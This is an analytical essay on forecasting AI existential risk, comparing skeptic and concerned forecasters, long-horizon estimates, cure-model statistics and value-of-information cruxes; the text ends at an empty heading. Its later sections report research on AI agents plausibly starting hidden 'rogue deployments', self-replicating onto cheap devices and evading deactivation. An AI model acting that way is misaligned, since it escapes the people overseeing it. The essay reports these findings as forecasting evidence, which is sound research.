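Suppose one person gives a 30% chance that a dictator uses AI to make life miserable for everyone, and another gives a 30% chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone. If a single question covers both outcomes, they appear to agree, though each may find the other's fear far-fetched.

Much of the apparent agreement on bad outcomes between the two groups in the study comes from counting very low well-being as one of them. The skeptics' median forecasts for bad outcomes before 2100 add up to 7.56%, of which very low well-being accounts for 6.5 points, or 86%. For the concerned group, it accounts for only 3 of 23.5 points, or 13%. Without the two well-being items, the other four medians add up to 1.06% for the skeptics and 20.5% for the concerned group, and the ratio between the groups' totals rises from 3 to 19.

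They also disagreed about what happens if AI doesn't go badly. Participants gave probabilities for two futures before 2100 in which people deploy powerful AI and most of humanity survives in reasonable comfort:

| Median country's life evaluation, out of 10 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |

A score above 8 would be a huge improvement, and the concerned group thought it almost three times as likely as the skeptics did. The typical concerned participant expected AI to turn out either wonderful or fatal, while the typical skeptic gave more weight to a world fairly similar to today's. The groups gave 60% and 70% chances of avoiding all six bad outcomes over a thousand years, but they may have been picturing quite different good outcomes.

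A better long-run question would ask about each outcome separately at each horizon. Six outcomes and three periods would require eighteen answers, which is a lot, but asking about just two outcomes, extinction caused by AI and everything else on the list, would be enough to learn the most important thing.

### Eleven people on each side

When two groups have the same median, it shows only that their middle forecasts match. If all 11 members of one group say 30%, the median is 30%. If five members of another group say 1%, one says 30% and five say 90%, the median is also 30%, but only one of them agrees with anyone in the first group.

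We don't have the individual answers to the thousand-year questions, so we can't tell how much they varied. But the skeptics' final forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of up to 20,000. After looking at how differently members of the same group responded to possible evidence, Rosenberg and colleagues wrote that they were probably measuring many sets of views about AI risk, not two.

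The published quartiles also show that the groups hadn't fully converged. The skeptics' median probability of no bad outcome by 3023 was 70%, which was above the concerned group's 75th percentile. So about three quarters or more of the concerned group thought the total risk was higher than the median skeptic did, even over the period where the two groups are said to agree.

Eleven people are also too few to locate a median precisely. If the skeptics had been a random sample from a larger population of skeptics, that population's median would fall between their third-lowest and third-highest answers about 93% of the time. That range is roughly the middle half of the skeptics' answers, and the concerned group's 60% lay inside that half, so we can't rule out that the two populations have the same median. But with a sample this small, we could easily miss a large difference.

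The organizers chose participants for their disagreement about 2100, not at random. People who are extreme on one question are usually less extreme on others, just as the tallest students in a school are usually not the heaviest. We should therefore expect the two groups to be closer on most other questions, including those about the next thousand years, even if timing has nothing to do with their disagreement. If the organizers had instead chosen people who disagreed about the next thousand years, the gap at that horizon would have been large by design.

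A study to test long-run agreement would recruit people without looking at their forecasts, or select some pairs for disagreeing about 2100 and others for disagreeing about 3000. No published study appears to have done this.

### When 30% means "I don't know"

A person who has no idea what the world will be like in 2700 still has to give a forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no evidence that anyone can do this well". Most research on forecasting skill concerns geopolitical questions that are settled within two years. The longest test they cite covers 25 years, a fortieth of the length of a thousand-year forecast. In that test, experts beat simple extrapolation on some types of questions but were much less accurate than they were over two years.

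One skeptic submitted a forecast for 2100 that was about 100 times the probability they got by working through a series of questions from the researcher Joe Carlsmith. They explained that they had been "hedging up", partly because 2100 was "too far away in time to have any idea what will happen" and partly because they disliked forecasting zero. If a horizon of 77 years can lead to such hedging, a horizon of a thousand years presumably can too, so some of the skeptics' 30% may reflect hedging rather than an expectation that AI will eventually go wrong.

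The probability of doom that someone assigns out of ignorance depends on how they divide up the possibilities. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows this with a model in which humanity survives if any one of four safeguards works: scientific barriers keep AI weak, people ban powerful AI, AI has safe goals, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. Someone who knows nothing might give each safeguard a 50% chance of working if the previous ones have failed. The chance of doom is then 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

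But some ways of detecting and disabling dangerous AI rely on other AI that has safe goals, and some amount to a ban. The first kind can't work if giving AI safe goals has already failed, and the second can't work if a ban has. If these two kinds and a third, independent kind are equally likely, the last safeguard's chance of working falls from 50% to a third of that, or one in six, and the probability of doom rises to 10.4%. If we instead add to the original model four safeguards that nobody has thought of yet, each with a 50% chance of working, the probability of doom falls to 0.5⁸, or 0.39%. The person's estimate can be 10.4% or 0.39% even though they haven't learned anything about AI.

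The thousand-year question had four boxes, three for periods and one for "none". A participant who split 100% equally between them would have put the risk at 75%, so the median skeptic, at 30%, wasn't doing that. But the skeptics gave 12% to the hundred years after 2100 and only 20% to the following 823 years. They may believe that the danger peaks in the 22nd century, or they may have given each period a moderate number without fully adjusting for its length. Giving half of a new group of participants a form that splits the 823-year box into eight boxes of about a century each would help distinguish these explanations. If that half gave a sharply higher total, a good deal of the original 30% would be due to the form's layout.

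### Reporting ignorance separately

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, an issue brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes asking forecasters how much they don't know. Lohn gives the example of estimating how likely a six-sided die is to show a star on the next roll when we have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

We can see three of the six sides, and one of them has a star. The evidence therefore supports a star to the degree 1/6, which Lohn calls *belief*. The other two visible sides don't have a star, so up to four sides might, and the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The difference of 3/6 is *ignorance*, which comes from the three sides we haven't seen. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

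For AI, Lohn would have each expert divide 100% between certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is then C, plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out. Lohn applies this to the groups' initial forecasts for 2100, rounded to 0.1% and 25%, and shows that both could come from people with exactly the same belief. The last two rows below apply the same formula to the thousand-year forecasts, with invented values of C, N and I:

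| | Belief (C) | Certainty against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, by 2100 | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned, by 2100 | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |
| Skeptics, by 3023 | 3% | 7% | 90% | 93% | 30% |
| Concerned, by 3023 | 36% | 54% | 10% | 46% | 40% |

In the first two rows, which are Lohn's, the groups' probabilities differ 250-fold even though they agree completely about the strength of the case for catastrophe. In the last two rows, the probabilities are close, but the concerned group thinks there is twelve times as much evidence for a bad outcome, while the skeptics mostly say they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups held the beliefs in the first two rows. Lohn expects from their written arguments that the concerned group would have a high C and the skeptics a high N, but we can't tell because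 nobody asked them.

The formula for probability is the weakest part of the proposal. If we had seen only one side of the die and it had a star, C would be 1/6 and N would be zero, so the formula would put the probability of a star at 100%. Most people would give the unseen sides some weight. If we split ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, Lohn's two groups would have probabilities of about 25% and 50%, and their disagreement would be twofold instead of 250-fold. So the demonstration works only for forecasters who leave their ignorance out of their probabilities, and the skeptic who was "hedging up" included theirs.

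Combining experts' judgments is also difficult, as Lohn acknowledges. If two independent experts assign 15% and 20% belief to catastrophe and treat the rest as unknown, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst chooses. Forecasters also have much less practice with belief and plausibility than with probabilities, so their answers could be less accurate.

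The most useful part of the proposal doesn't need this arithmetic. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A skeptic who gives 30% by 3023 and answers "weak" to both questions holds a very different view from one who gives the same probability and answers "strong" to both. If most skeptics answered "weak" to both, it would be misleading to say that they share the concerned group's worries on a longer timescale.

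### Whether to use the numbers at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further than Lohn and argue that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities at all. They write that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

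A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do. But the comparisons proposed for AI, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about the chance of building superintelligent AI or losing control of it. A forecaster can also calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to larger ones, and can use nuclear test data to estimate how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. No such theory exists for technology and politics. Finally, a forecaster can ask to be trusted because of a good forecasting record.

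A good forecasting record is less informative than it sounds when an event is very unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who is identical except that they never forecast below 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A superforecaster's record therefore can't show whether an estimate of 0.12% by 2100 is more accurate than one of 1%.

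This objection is weaker for the thousand-year forecasts, because 30% and 40% aren't tiny probabilities, and forecasters can show that events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. But that record would come from elections and wars in the next year or two, and nobody can check the forecasts for 3023 in time to learn from them. The lack of comparable events and of a theory is also a more serious problem over a thousand years than over 77.

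Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments have to justify burdensome restrictions to people who disagree, and that they can't do so with a guess about AI risk. They don't object to forecasting the risk as research, or to companies using the results. They also think the estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

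A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's other claim, that restricting AI is unnecessary or would make things worse. The reader wanted policies that would also help if the risk is high. This seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't lower the risk.

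In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger defends forecasting by saying that decision-makers are already "implicitly making and relying on forecasts". A minister who spends nothing on AI safety is acting as if the risk were small, and one who halts a training run is acting as if it were large. Unless they state a probability, nobody can point out that their estimate is out of line with what most experts believe. Karger compares this to inflation, for which economists have collected professional forecasts since the 1960s.

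The comparison with inflation forecasts is only partly convincing, because economists soon find out what inflation was and can learn which forecasters to trust. Karger's argument justifies writing probabilities down, but it doesn't make them accurate, and Karger accepts that experts and superforecasters "might both be wrong".

Both sides of this debate can accept the thousand-year forecasts as evidence of what 22 people think, whether or not the forecasts are accurate. The forecasts show that the skeptics put more of their risk after 2100. But the fact that two opposing groups both arrived at roughly a third doesn't establish that the risk is about a third. People who are guessing can easily make similar guesses, and these participants had also spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments.

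| If two groups... | We can infer that... | We can't infer that... |
|---|---|---|
| give similar probabilities for a broad set of outcomes by a late date | neither group's typical member thinks AI is safe forever | they agree about extinction, or about any other single outcome |
| are closer for a late date than for an early one, on the same event | the less worried group puts more of its risk late, if the totals are well below 100% | they see the same danger in any given year |
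| both give probabilities close to 100% for a late date | both think catastrophe is almost certain eventually | their hazards are similar |
| have similar medians | the middle answers are similar | most members agree, or other skeptics and worried experts would |
| both give about a third for a date centuries away | neither group's typical member is confident that the event will happen | the evidence is strong, or the true risk is about a third |

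## Finding evidence that tells late from never

Nobody alive today will see whether the forecasts for 3023 come true. A few decades without an AI catastrophe would be only weak evidence of which group was closer to the truth, and especially weak for telling a late catastrophe from one that never comes.

### What quiet years teach

Petra, the hypothetical forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a hazard of 1% a year, sees about a 10% chance of one within a decade. Otto's hazard is a tenth of Petra's, so Otto sees about a 1% chance. Suppose an onlooker thinks Petra and Otto are equally likely to be right, and ten years then pass without a catastrophe. Petra gave this outcome a 90.5% chance and Otto gave it 99.0%, so the odds between them become 90.5 to 99.0. The onlooker should now give Petra a 48% chance of being right and Otto 52%.

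The odds move so little because Petra and Otto both expected a quiet decade. The onlooker would have to wait 244 years to become 90% confident that Otto is right.

Telling late from never is even harder. Rosa is certain that AI will eventually destroy humanity, but sees only a 1% chance of this before the end of 2200. Stan thinks it will never happen. They disagree as much as possible about whether it will happen, yet someone who started out giving each of them a 50% chance of being right would, after 174 years without a catastrophe, still give Rosa 49.7% and Stan 50.3%.

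For some pairs of forecasters, even an endless wait wouldn't settle who is right. Bert gives AI catastrophe a 40% chance of ever happening and Dan gives it 10%, so Bert gives a 60% chance that it never happens and Dan gives 90%. If we start out thinking they are equally likely to be right, time without a catastrophe could never move us past 40% for Bert and 60% for Dan. Reaching 2100 without one wouldn't move us at all, because both gave a 9% chance of catastrophe by then.

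A quiet period can still change one person's mind a great deal if that person expected the catastrophe soon. After t quiet years, a forecaster's ultimate probability becomes

π·(1 − G(t)) / (1 − π·G(t))

| Forecaster | π at end of 2026 | If quiet to end of 2036 | If quiet to end of 2100 | If quiet to end of 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | 25% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
| Bert | 40% | 39% | 34% | 27% |
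| Dan | 10% | 7% | 0.8% | 0.03% |

Anna and Bert start with the same π and live through the same 74 years. By the end, Anna thinks the danger is over, and Bert has hardly changed his mind. Quiet years are good evidence of a low π only for people who already believe that the catastrophe would have come early.

The same calculation works for the two groups in the 2023 study, who gave medians of 35% and 7.6% for a bad outcome before 2100. If none happens by then, even odds between those two forecasts will move to 41% for the concerned group's and 59% for the skeptics'. (This is a calculation from the published medians.)

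### Why cure models need long follow-up

Medical researchers face this problem when they use a cure model to estimate what share of patients will never relapse. Here π is the share who will, and G describes when. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, explain when data can separate π from G. The researchers have to keep observing some patients for at least as long as the slowest relapse can take:

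longest follow-up ≥ latest possible relapse

If this condition fails, a patient who is still well when the study ends may be cured or may relapse the next year, and the data can't show which. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues illustrate this with a leukemia trial. Over the full 7.3 years, the survival curve levels off, with no relapses or deaths for more than a year before the end. If the same data are cut off after one year, the curve is still falling, and nobody could tell where it will level off.

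A curve that looks level can also mislead, because a few patients may relapse very late. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, note that short follow-up often makes the cured share look too high. But Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a comparison of early and late results from six cancer trials, in which the early estimates of average survival were sometimes far off, in no predictable direction.

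We have only one civilization to observe, and it hasn't had an AI catastrophe. If π is the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, and G(t) is the probability that it happens within t years given that it ever does, then the probability of t years without one is 1 − π·G(t). This equals 100%, a perfect fit to what has happened so far, if π is zero, but also if π is 1 and G(t) is zero, meaning that catastrophe is certain but was never going to come this early. The data alone therefore can't separate π from timing. Observing more civilizations wouldn't help. If a thousand of them all went ten years without a catastrophe, we would learn that π·G(10) is small, but not which of the two factors makes it small.

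A standard statistical test of whether follow-up is long enough depends on the gap between the last relapse and the end of the study. It can't be applied here because no AI catastrophe has happened. An analyst could instead assume a mathematical shape for G, but with no events to check it against, the assumed shape would determine the answer.

Silva-Resende and colleagues list several definitions of the "time to cure", including the earliest time at which a patient who is still well has a 95% chance of being cured. By that definition, Anna would declare humanity cured in 2063 and Bert in 2759. They can't agree on how long to wait because that depends on the timing distribution, which is what they disagree about.

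Follow-up can also be long enough for one kind of patient but too short for another, and *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (2025) addresses this problem. Similarly, ten safe years with powerful AI might nearly rule out a sudden takeover but leave a slow loss of control as likely as before.

Before looking at any data, Mudunkotuwa and colleagues ask doctors whether late relapses are plausible for the disease. Forecasters can similarly look for events in the next few years that would show whether the causes of a catastrophe are present.

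### Measuring how much an event would teach

Rosenberg and colleagues had participants in the 2023 study propose such events, which they call cruxes, and measured how useful each one would be. Their *value of information* (VOI) is the amount by which a person expects their forecast to improve once they know whether the crux C has happened. U is the outcome that they ultimately care about, here existential catastrophe by 2100:

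VOI = P(C)·D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C)·D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D comes from the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster assigned to what happened. If the right probability is q, D(q, p) is the average improvement in the score from forecasting q instead of p.

In an example from the study, Alice gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she would raise her forecast to 28%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 15.7%. The value of information (VOI) of this crux is 0.0045, using logarithms to base 10. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe happens would have a VOI of 0.217, so the crux gives Alice 2.1% of the maximum, which is similar to the result for the concerned group's best questions.

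By the same measure, waiting through the next ten years is worth about 3% of the maximum to an onlooker who wants to know whether Petra or Otto is right. But about 95% of that value comes from the possibility that the catastrophe happens, in which case the answer would be of little use to anyone.

*Value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how much closer two people expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer to a question. Suppose one person gives extinction a 1% chance and another gives it 40%, but both would say 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 they will almost agree. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question with positive VOD a convergent crux. If VOD is negative, the two people expect the answer to move their forecasts further apart.

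### The best question found in 2023

None of the questions that would be settled by 2030 came close to that ideal. The best was whether ARC Evals (now called METR) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could do three things: make effective plans to replicate autonomously, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". This question, counting both a quick and a more careful version, was the most convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The next most frequent top crux ranked first for only seven pairs.

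The pair in the middle of the ranking was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, forecast in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| The same, if evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| The same, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that evaluators find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

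Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two chances in the last row into a single chance of 22.2% and reported an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. Weighting the two gaps directly by that chance gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.6%. The difference probably arises because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then converted the percentage back into points. By either calculation, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

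The small improvement exists only because Blake and Yael disagree about what the evaluators will find. A consistent person can't expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average, so the expected gap stays at 22.7 points under Yael's probabilities, though it shrinks to 20.9 under Blake's. Two people who agree about how likely an event is therefore can't both expect its outcome to bring their forecasts closer, at least in percentage points, unless it might reverse which of them is more worried.

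Resolving some questions would widen the gap between the groups. The most divisive question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, would drop to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic who put it at almost zero, would keep the same estimate either way. Both thought the researchers unlikely to change their minds, so the expected gap between Riley and Claire grew by about a tenth.

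Six popular or plausible questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year. Another fairly uninformative question was whether AI would solve one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030. The skeptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. Judging by the medians, the concerned group would be slightly less worried if it happened and would put the risk at 20% instead of 23.75%, while the skeptics would hardly react.

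### How the question stands in 2026

No evaluator appears to have announced all three abilities in the best convergent question, but the evidence is now much closer to a yes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make it highly robust, so they fell short of the question's requirement that AI can successfully evade deactivation. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

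Replication is closer. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of whether models could spread across cheap devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. In simplified tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate. They note that such a replicator would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

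These tests probably don't settle the question, which requires real-world conditions or a close simulation. The researchers had removed some security steps, according to *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. Still, with four years left, the skeptics' median of 1% for a yes looks far too low, and the concerned group's 25% may be too low as well.

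A yes would barely narrow the gap between the groups. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% and the median concerned participant would stay at 25%, so the gap would still be 24 points, although the ratio would fall from 250 to 25. For Blake and Yael, a yes would widen the gap to 30 points. Most of the expected convergence came from the possibility that evaluators would find nothing and the concerned group would become less worried.

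### Better questions and a check on old forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute also tried to find better questions by interviewing people. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which plausible events would substantially change their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers turned the responses into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answer to each would change their forecasts.

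McCaslin and colleagues then compared 13 of these questions with ten popular ones from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the website questions. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites (p = 0.025). The best question overall, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, had 6.3% of the maximum VOI. The best website question, about success in aligning superintelligent AI, had 0.28%.

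The method clearly finds better questions, but it was tested on only eight people, all fairly skeptical about AI risk. The best question also involves a disaster that everyone would want to prevent. A less deadly alternative, which scored 3.6%, was whether AI systems would deprive people of basic rights on a large scale by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's adults from voting in a national election.

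Both studies measured how much people *expect* to learn, but some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the answers to the 38 of 172 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress, giving an average probability of 9.7% to the actual results on four AI benchmarks, while the domain experts gave 24.6%. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

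That one result favors the experts' view of AI progress by 3.7 to 1, whereas ten quiet years favor Otto over Petra by only 1.1 to 1. The four results aren't independent, so multiplying their ratios would exaggerate the case for the experts' view, but the results still provide far more evidence than a quiet decade would.

However, this evidence is about how fast AI improves, not how dangerous it is. The two groups were also about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and the experts overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture by more than the superforecasters did. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show whose forecasts for 2100 deserve more trust. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance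 and the experts 9%.

### Which evidence is about timing

None of these studies directly separates late from never, because they all measure changes in the probability of catastrophe by 2100, which is π multiplied by G. Suppose evaluators find that AI can replicate and evade shutdown. Bert concludes that the catastrophe, if it comes, will come much sooner, and cuts his half-life from 200 years to 50. Dan keeps his timing but concludes that AI is more dangerous, and raises his π from 10% to 28%. Both forecasts for 2100 rise from 9% to 26%, so the study would calculate the same VOI for both. But Bert's forecast for 3026 rises only from 39% to 40%, while Dan's rises from 10% to 28%.

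Participants gave both kinds of reasoning in their comments. Xander, in the concerned group, would add ten points if the answer were yes, because powerful AI would be closer. Zoe, in the same group, would be a little less worried because the evaluations had caught the problem. Riley expected both effects and didn't know which would be larger.

The table below gives the median forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 for several cruxes with a 2030 deadline. The last column is an interpretation, since the study had no question about it.

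| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if yes / if no | Skeptics, if yes / if no | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 10% / 25.8% | 0.05% / 0.11% | Timing |
| The computing power needed for a top result falls 100-fold in a month | 32% / 23.1% | 0.3% / 0.1% | Timing |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% | Whether |
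| Top forecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% | Both |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% | Both |

A fall in investment is the clearest example of evidence that would affect the skeptics' views on timing. Many of them expected very powerful AI eventually, so a slowdown would mostly reassure them that it won't arrive before 2100. A solution to alignment could remove the danger permanently, but the skeptics said it wouldn't affect their forecasts at all. Evidence that would settle for one group whether a catastrophe will happen can therefore be useless to the other.

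Researchers could separate the two effects by asking about each crux twice, once with catastrophe by 2100 as the outcome and once with catastrophe by 3000. Skeptics could also learn more with the later date. For someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance by 2100, even evidence that revealed the outcome with certainty would have a VOI of only 0.0034. For someone who gives 30%, the skeptics' figure for the broader set of bad outcomes by 3023, it would have a VOI of 0.27, or 77 times as much.

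### Scoring forecasts before the deadline

A forecast for 2100 or 3000 doesn't have to go unscored until then. Medical statisticians routinely score predictions for patients who are still alive when a study ends, whose survival times they call *censored*. They know that the patient lived at least that long, and they score the prediction on that fact. With natural logarithms, the log score works like this:

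- If nothing has happened by time c, the score is ln S(c), which equals −H(c).
- If the event happened at time t, the score is ln h(t) − H(t).

Each year without the event therefore lowers a forecaster's score by exactly the hazard they gave for that year, and a forecaster who predicted a high hazard regains some of the lost score if the event happens. Honest forecasts get the best score on average, as long as the date of scoring doesn't depend on whether the event is coming.

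Simpler scoring methods can reward bad forecasts. If 100 separate events each have a 10% chance of happening by 2036 and a 40% chance by 2100, about ten will have happened by 2036 and the rest will still be open. If the organizers score only the settled questions then, someone who gave every event a 99% chance by 2100 will get a nearly perfect score, because every settled answer is a yes. If they count the open questions as noes, someone who said 10% by 2100 will beat someone who correctly said 40%.

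The log score avoids both mistakes, but it can't add to the information that quiet years contain. After ten quiet years, Petra scores −0.10 and Otto −0.01. The difference is just the logarithm of the change in the odds between them. After 74 quiet years, Bert and Dan have almost the same score, −0.095 and −0.097.

An early score also can't separate π from G. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause a major harm event by the end of 2050, with a quarter of that chance by 2031. Suppose another forecaster gave 31%, with half of it by 2031. Both forecasts therefore give a 15.5% chance by 2031, and if no such event has happened by the end of that year, both score −0.17.

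Extinction causes a worse problem, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q should normally expect a score of p·ln(q) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p. But if a yes can never be recorded, only the second term counts. That term is highest when q is zero, so a forecaster who cares only about their score should say that extinction is impossible.

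Tournament organizers can reduce this problem by scoring forecasts of events that leave survivors, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, or of nearer events, such as the evaluators' findings. They then have to assume that people who forecast those events well also forecast extinction well, and the tournament's results so far give little support for that assumption.

Another approach is a bet in which the skeptic pays first. Otto gives Petra $1 now, and Petra repays it with a premium in ten years if there has been no catastrophe. Ignoring interest, Petra should agree to repay up to $1.11 and Otto should want at least $1.01, so both can gain. But over ten years, $1 grows to $1.34 at 3% annual interest and to $1.48 at 4%. A one-percentage-point disagreement about interest rates would change the fair repayment by about as much as their entire disagreement about AI.

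## Deciding what to do when people agree on whether but not on when

Interest rates complicate policy as well as bets, because a government that discounts the future gives a late catastrophe less weight than an early one. Even so, only some decisions depend on timing. A minister deciding whether to hold back a new AI model next spring needs to know the risk of catastrophe over the next year or two, and an estimate of 30% by 3026 is almost no help. In deciding whether to build an AI that nobody could ever switch off, the chance that it eventually goes wrong matters more than the date. Requiring companies to report serious accidents costs so little that it is worth doing whether the risk is 1% or 30%, early or late.

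### The same 30%, early or late

Tara and Uwe, two more hypothetical forecasters, both give a 30% chance that AI makes humanity extinct by the end of 3026, and neither sees any danger after that. Tara puts 24 of the 30 percentage points before the end of 2050, at one point a year, and spreads the other 6 over the remaining centuries. Uwe spreads all 30 evenly over the thousand years, at 0.03 points a year.

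How much worse Tara's forecast is depends on whose losses count:

| Whose losses count | Tara's expected loss | Uwe's expected loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 7.0 years of life each | 0.32 years of life each | 22 |
| All generations, discounted at 2% a year | 19% of the discounted future | 1.5% of the discounted future | 13 |
| All generations, no discounting | 30% of the future | 30% of the future | 1.0 |

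The first row assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that the share of them still alive falls steadily to zero over 80 years. The other rows assume a constant population. In the last row, humanity would otherwise survive for a million years, so it makes almost no difference whether extinction comes in 2040 or 2900. If humanity had only a thousand years left anyway, Tara's loss would be 27% and Uwe's 15%.

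At a discount rate of 2% a year, the deaths of 8.3 billion people a thousand years from now count for about as much as 21 deaths today. Economists discount money partly because they expect future people to be richer, but that is no reason to care less about whether those people die.

However, we can't determine when to act from the size of the loss. Someone who cares equally about all generations could agree with Tara and Uwe about how bad the outcomes they forecast would be, and still want to start work today in one case and in 2100 in the other.

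### Whether a late danger can wait

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The argument behind the joke is that the problem is too far off to work on usefully now, and that people living nearer the time will know much more.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) with the example of an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would call it too soon to worry, or wait until 2068 to start on a defense, because nobody would know in advance how long one would take to build. Russell also thought the Mars comparison was unfair, because companies are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable, while nobody is moving billions of people to Mars.

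Ng and Russell could agree on the date and still disagree about what to do. If a defense against the asteroid takes ten years, people can wait for forty. If it takes sixty, they are already late. An AI catastrophe has no known date, so the same reasoning needs probabilities. Suppose that making AI safe takes twenty years of work and removes all the danger from then on:

| Work starts | Risk averted, Tara | Risk averted, Uwe |
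|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 points | 29.4 points |
| In ten years | 6 points | 29.1 points |

Tara loses more by waiting, but the project as a whole is worth more to Uwe, because most of the danger Tara fears would arrive before the work was finished. Tara should prefer measures that work within a few years, even if they are crude. Uwe has time for slow, fundamental research. But Uwe would be tempted by the same calculation to wait again in 2036 and 2046, and a hundred ten-year delays add up to the whole 30 points.

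The deadline for preparation may also come long before the catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, so people would have to get the AI's goals right before the takeover, even if extinction followed centuries later. Someone who expects a takeover in 2040 and extinction in 2600 has until 2040 to prepare.

Ng's argument also assumes that later people will be better placed to act. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of the time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are advanced enough to learn a great deal from. If so, Ng was right to wait in 2015, but that reason for waiting has largely gone. Later people could also be worse placed, if companies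 and armies depend on AI they can't easily turn off.

### When faster progress lowers the total risk

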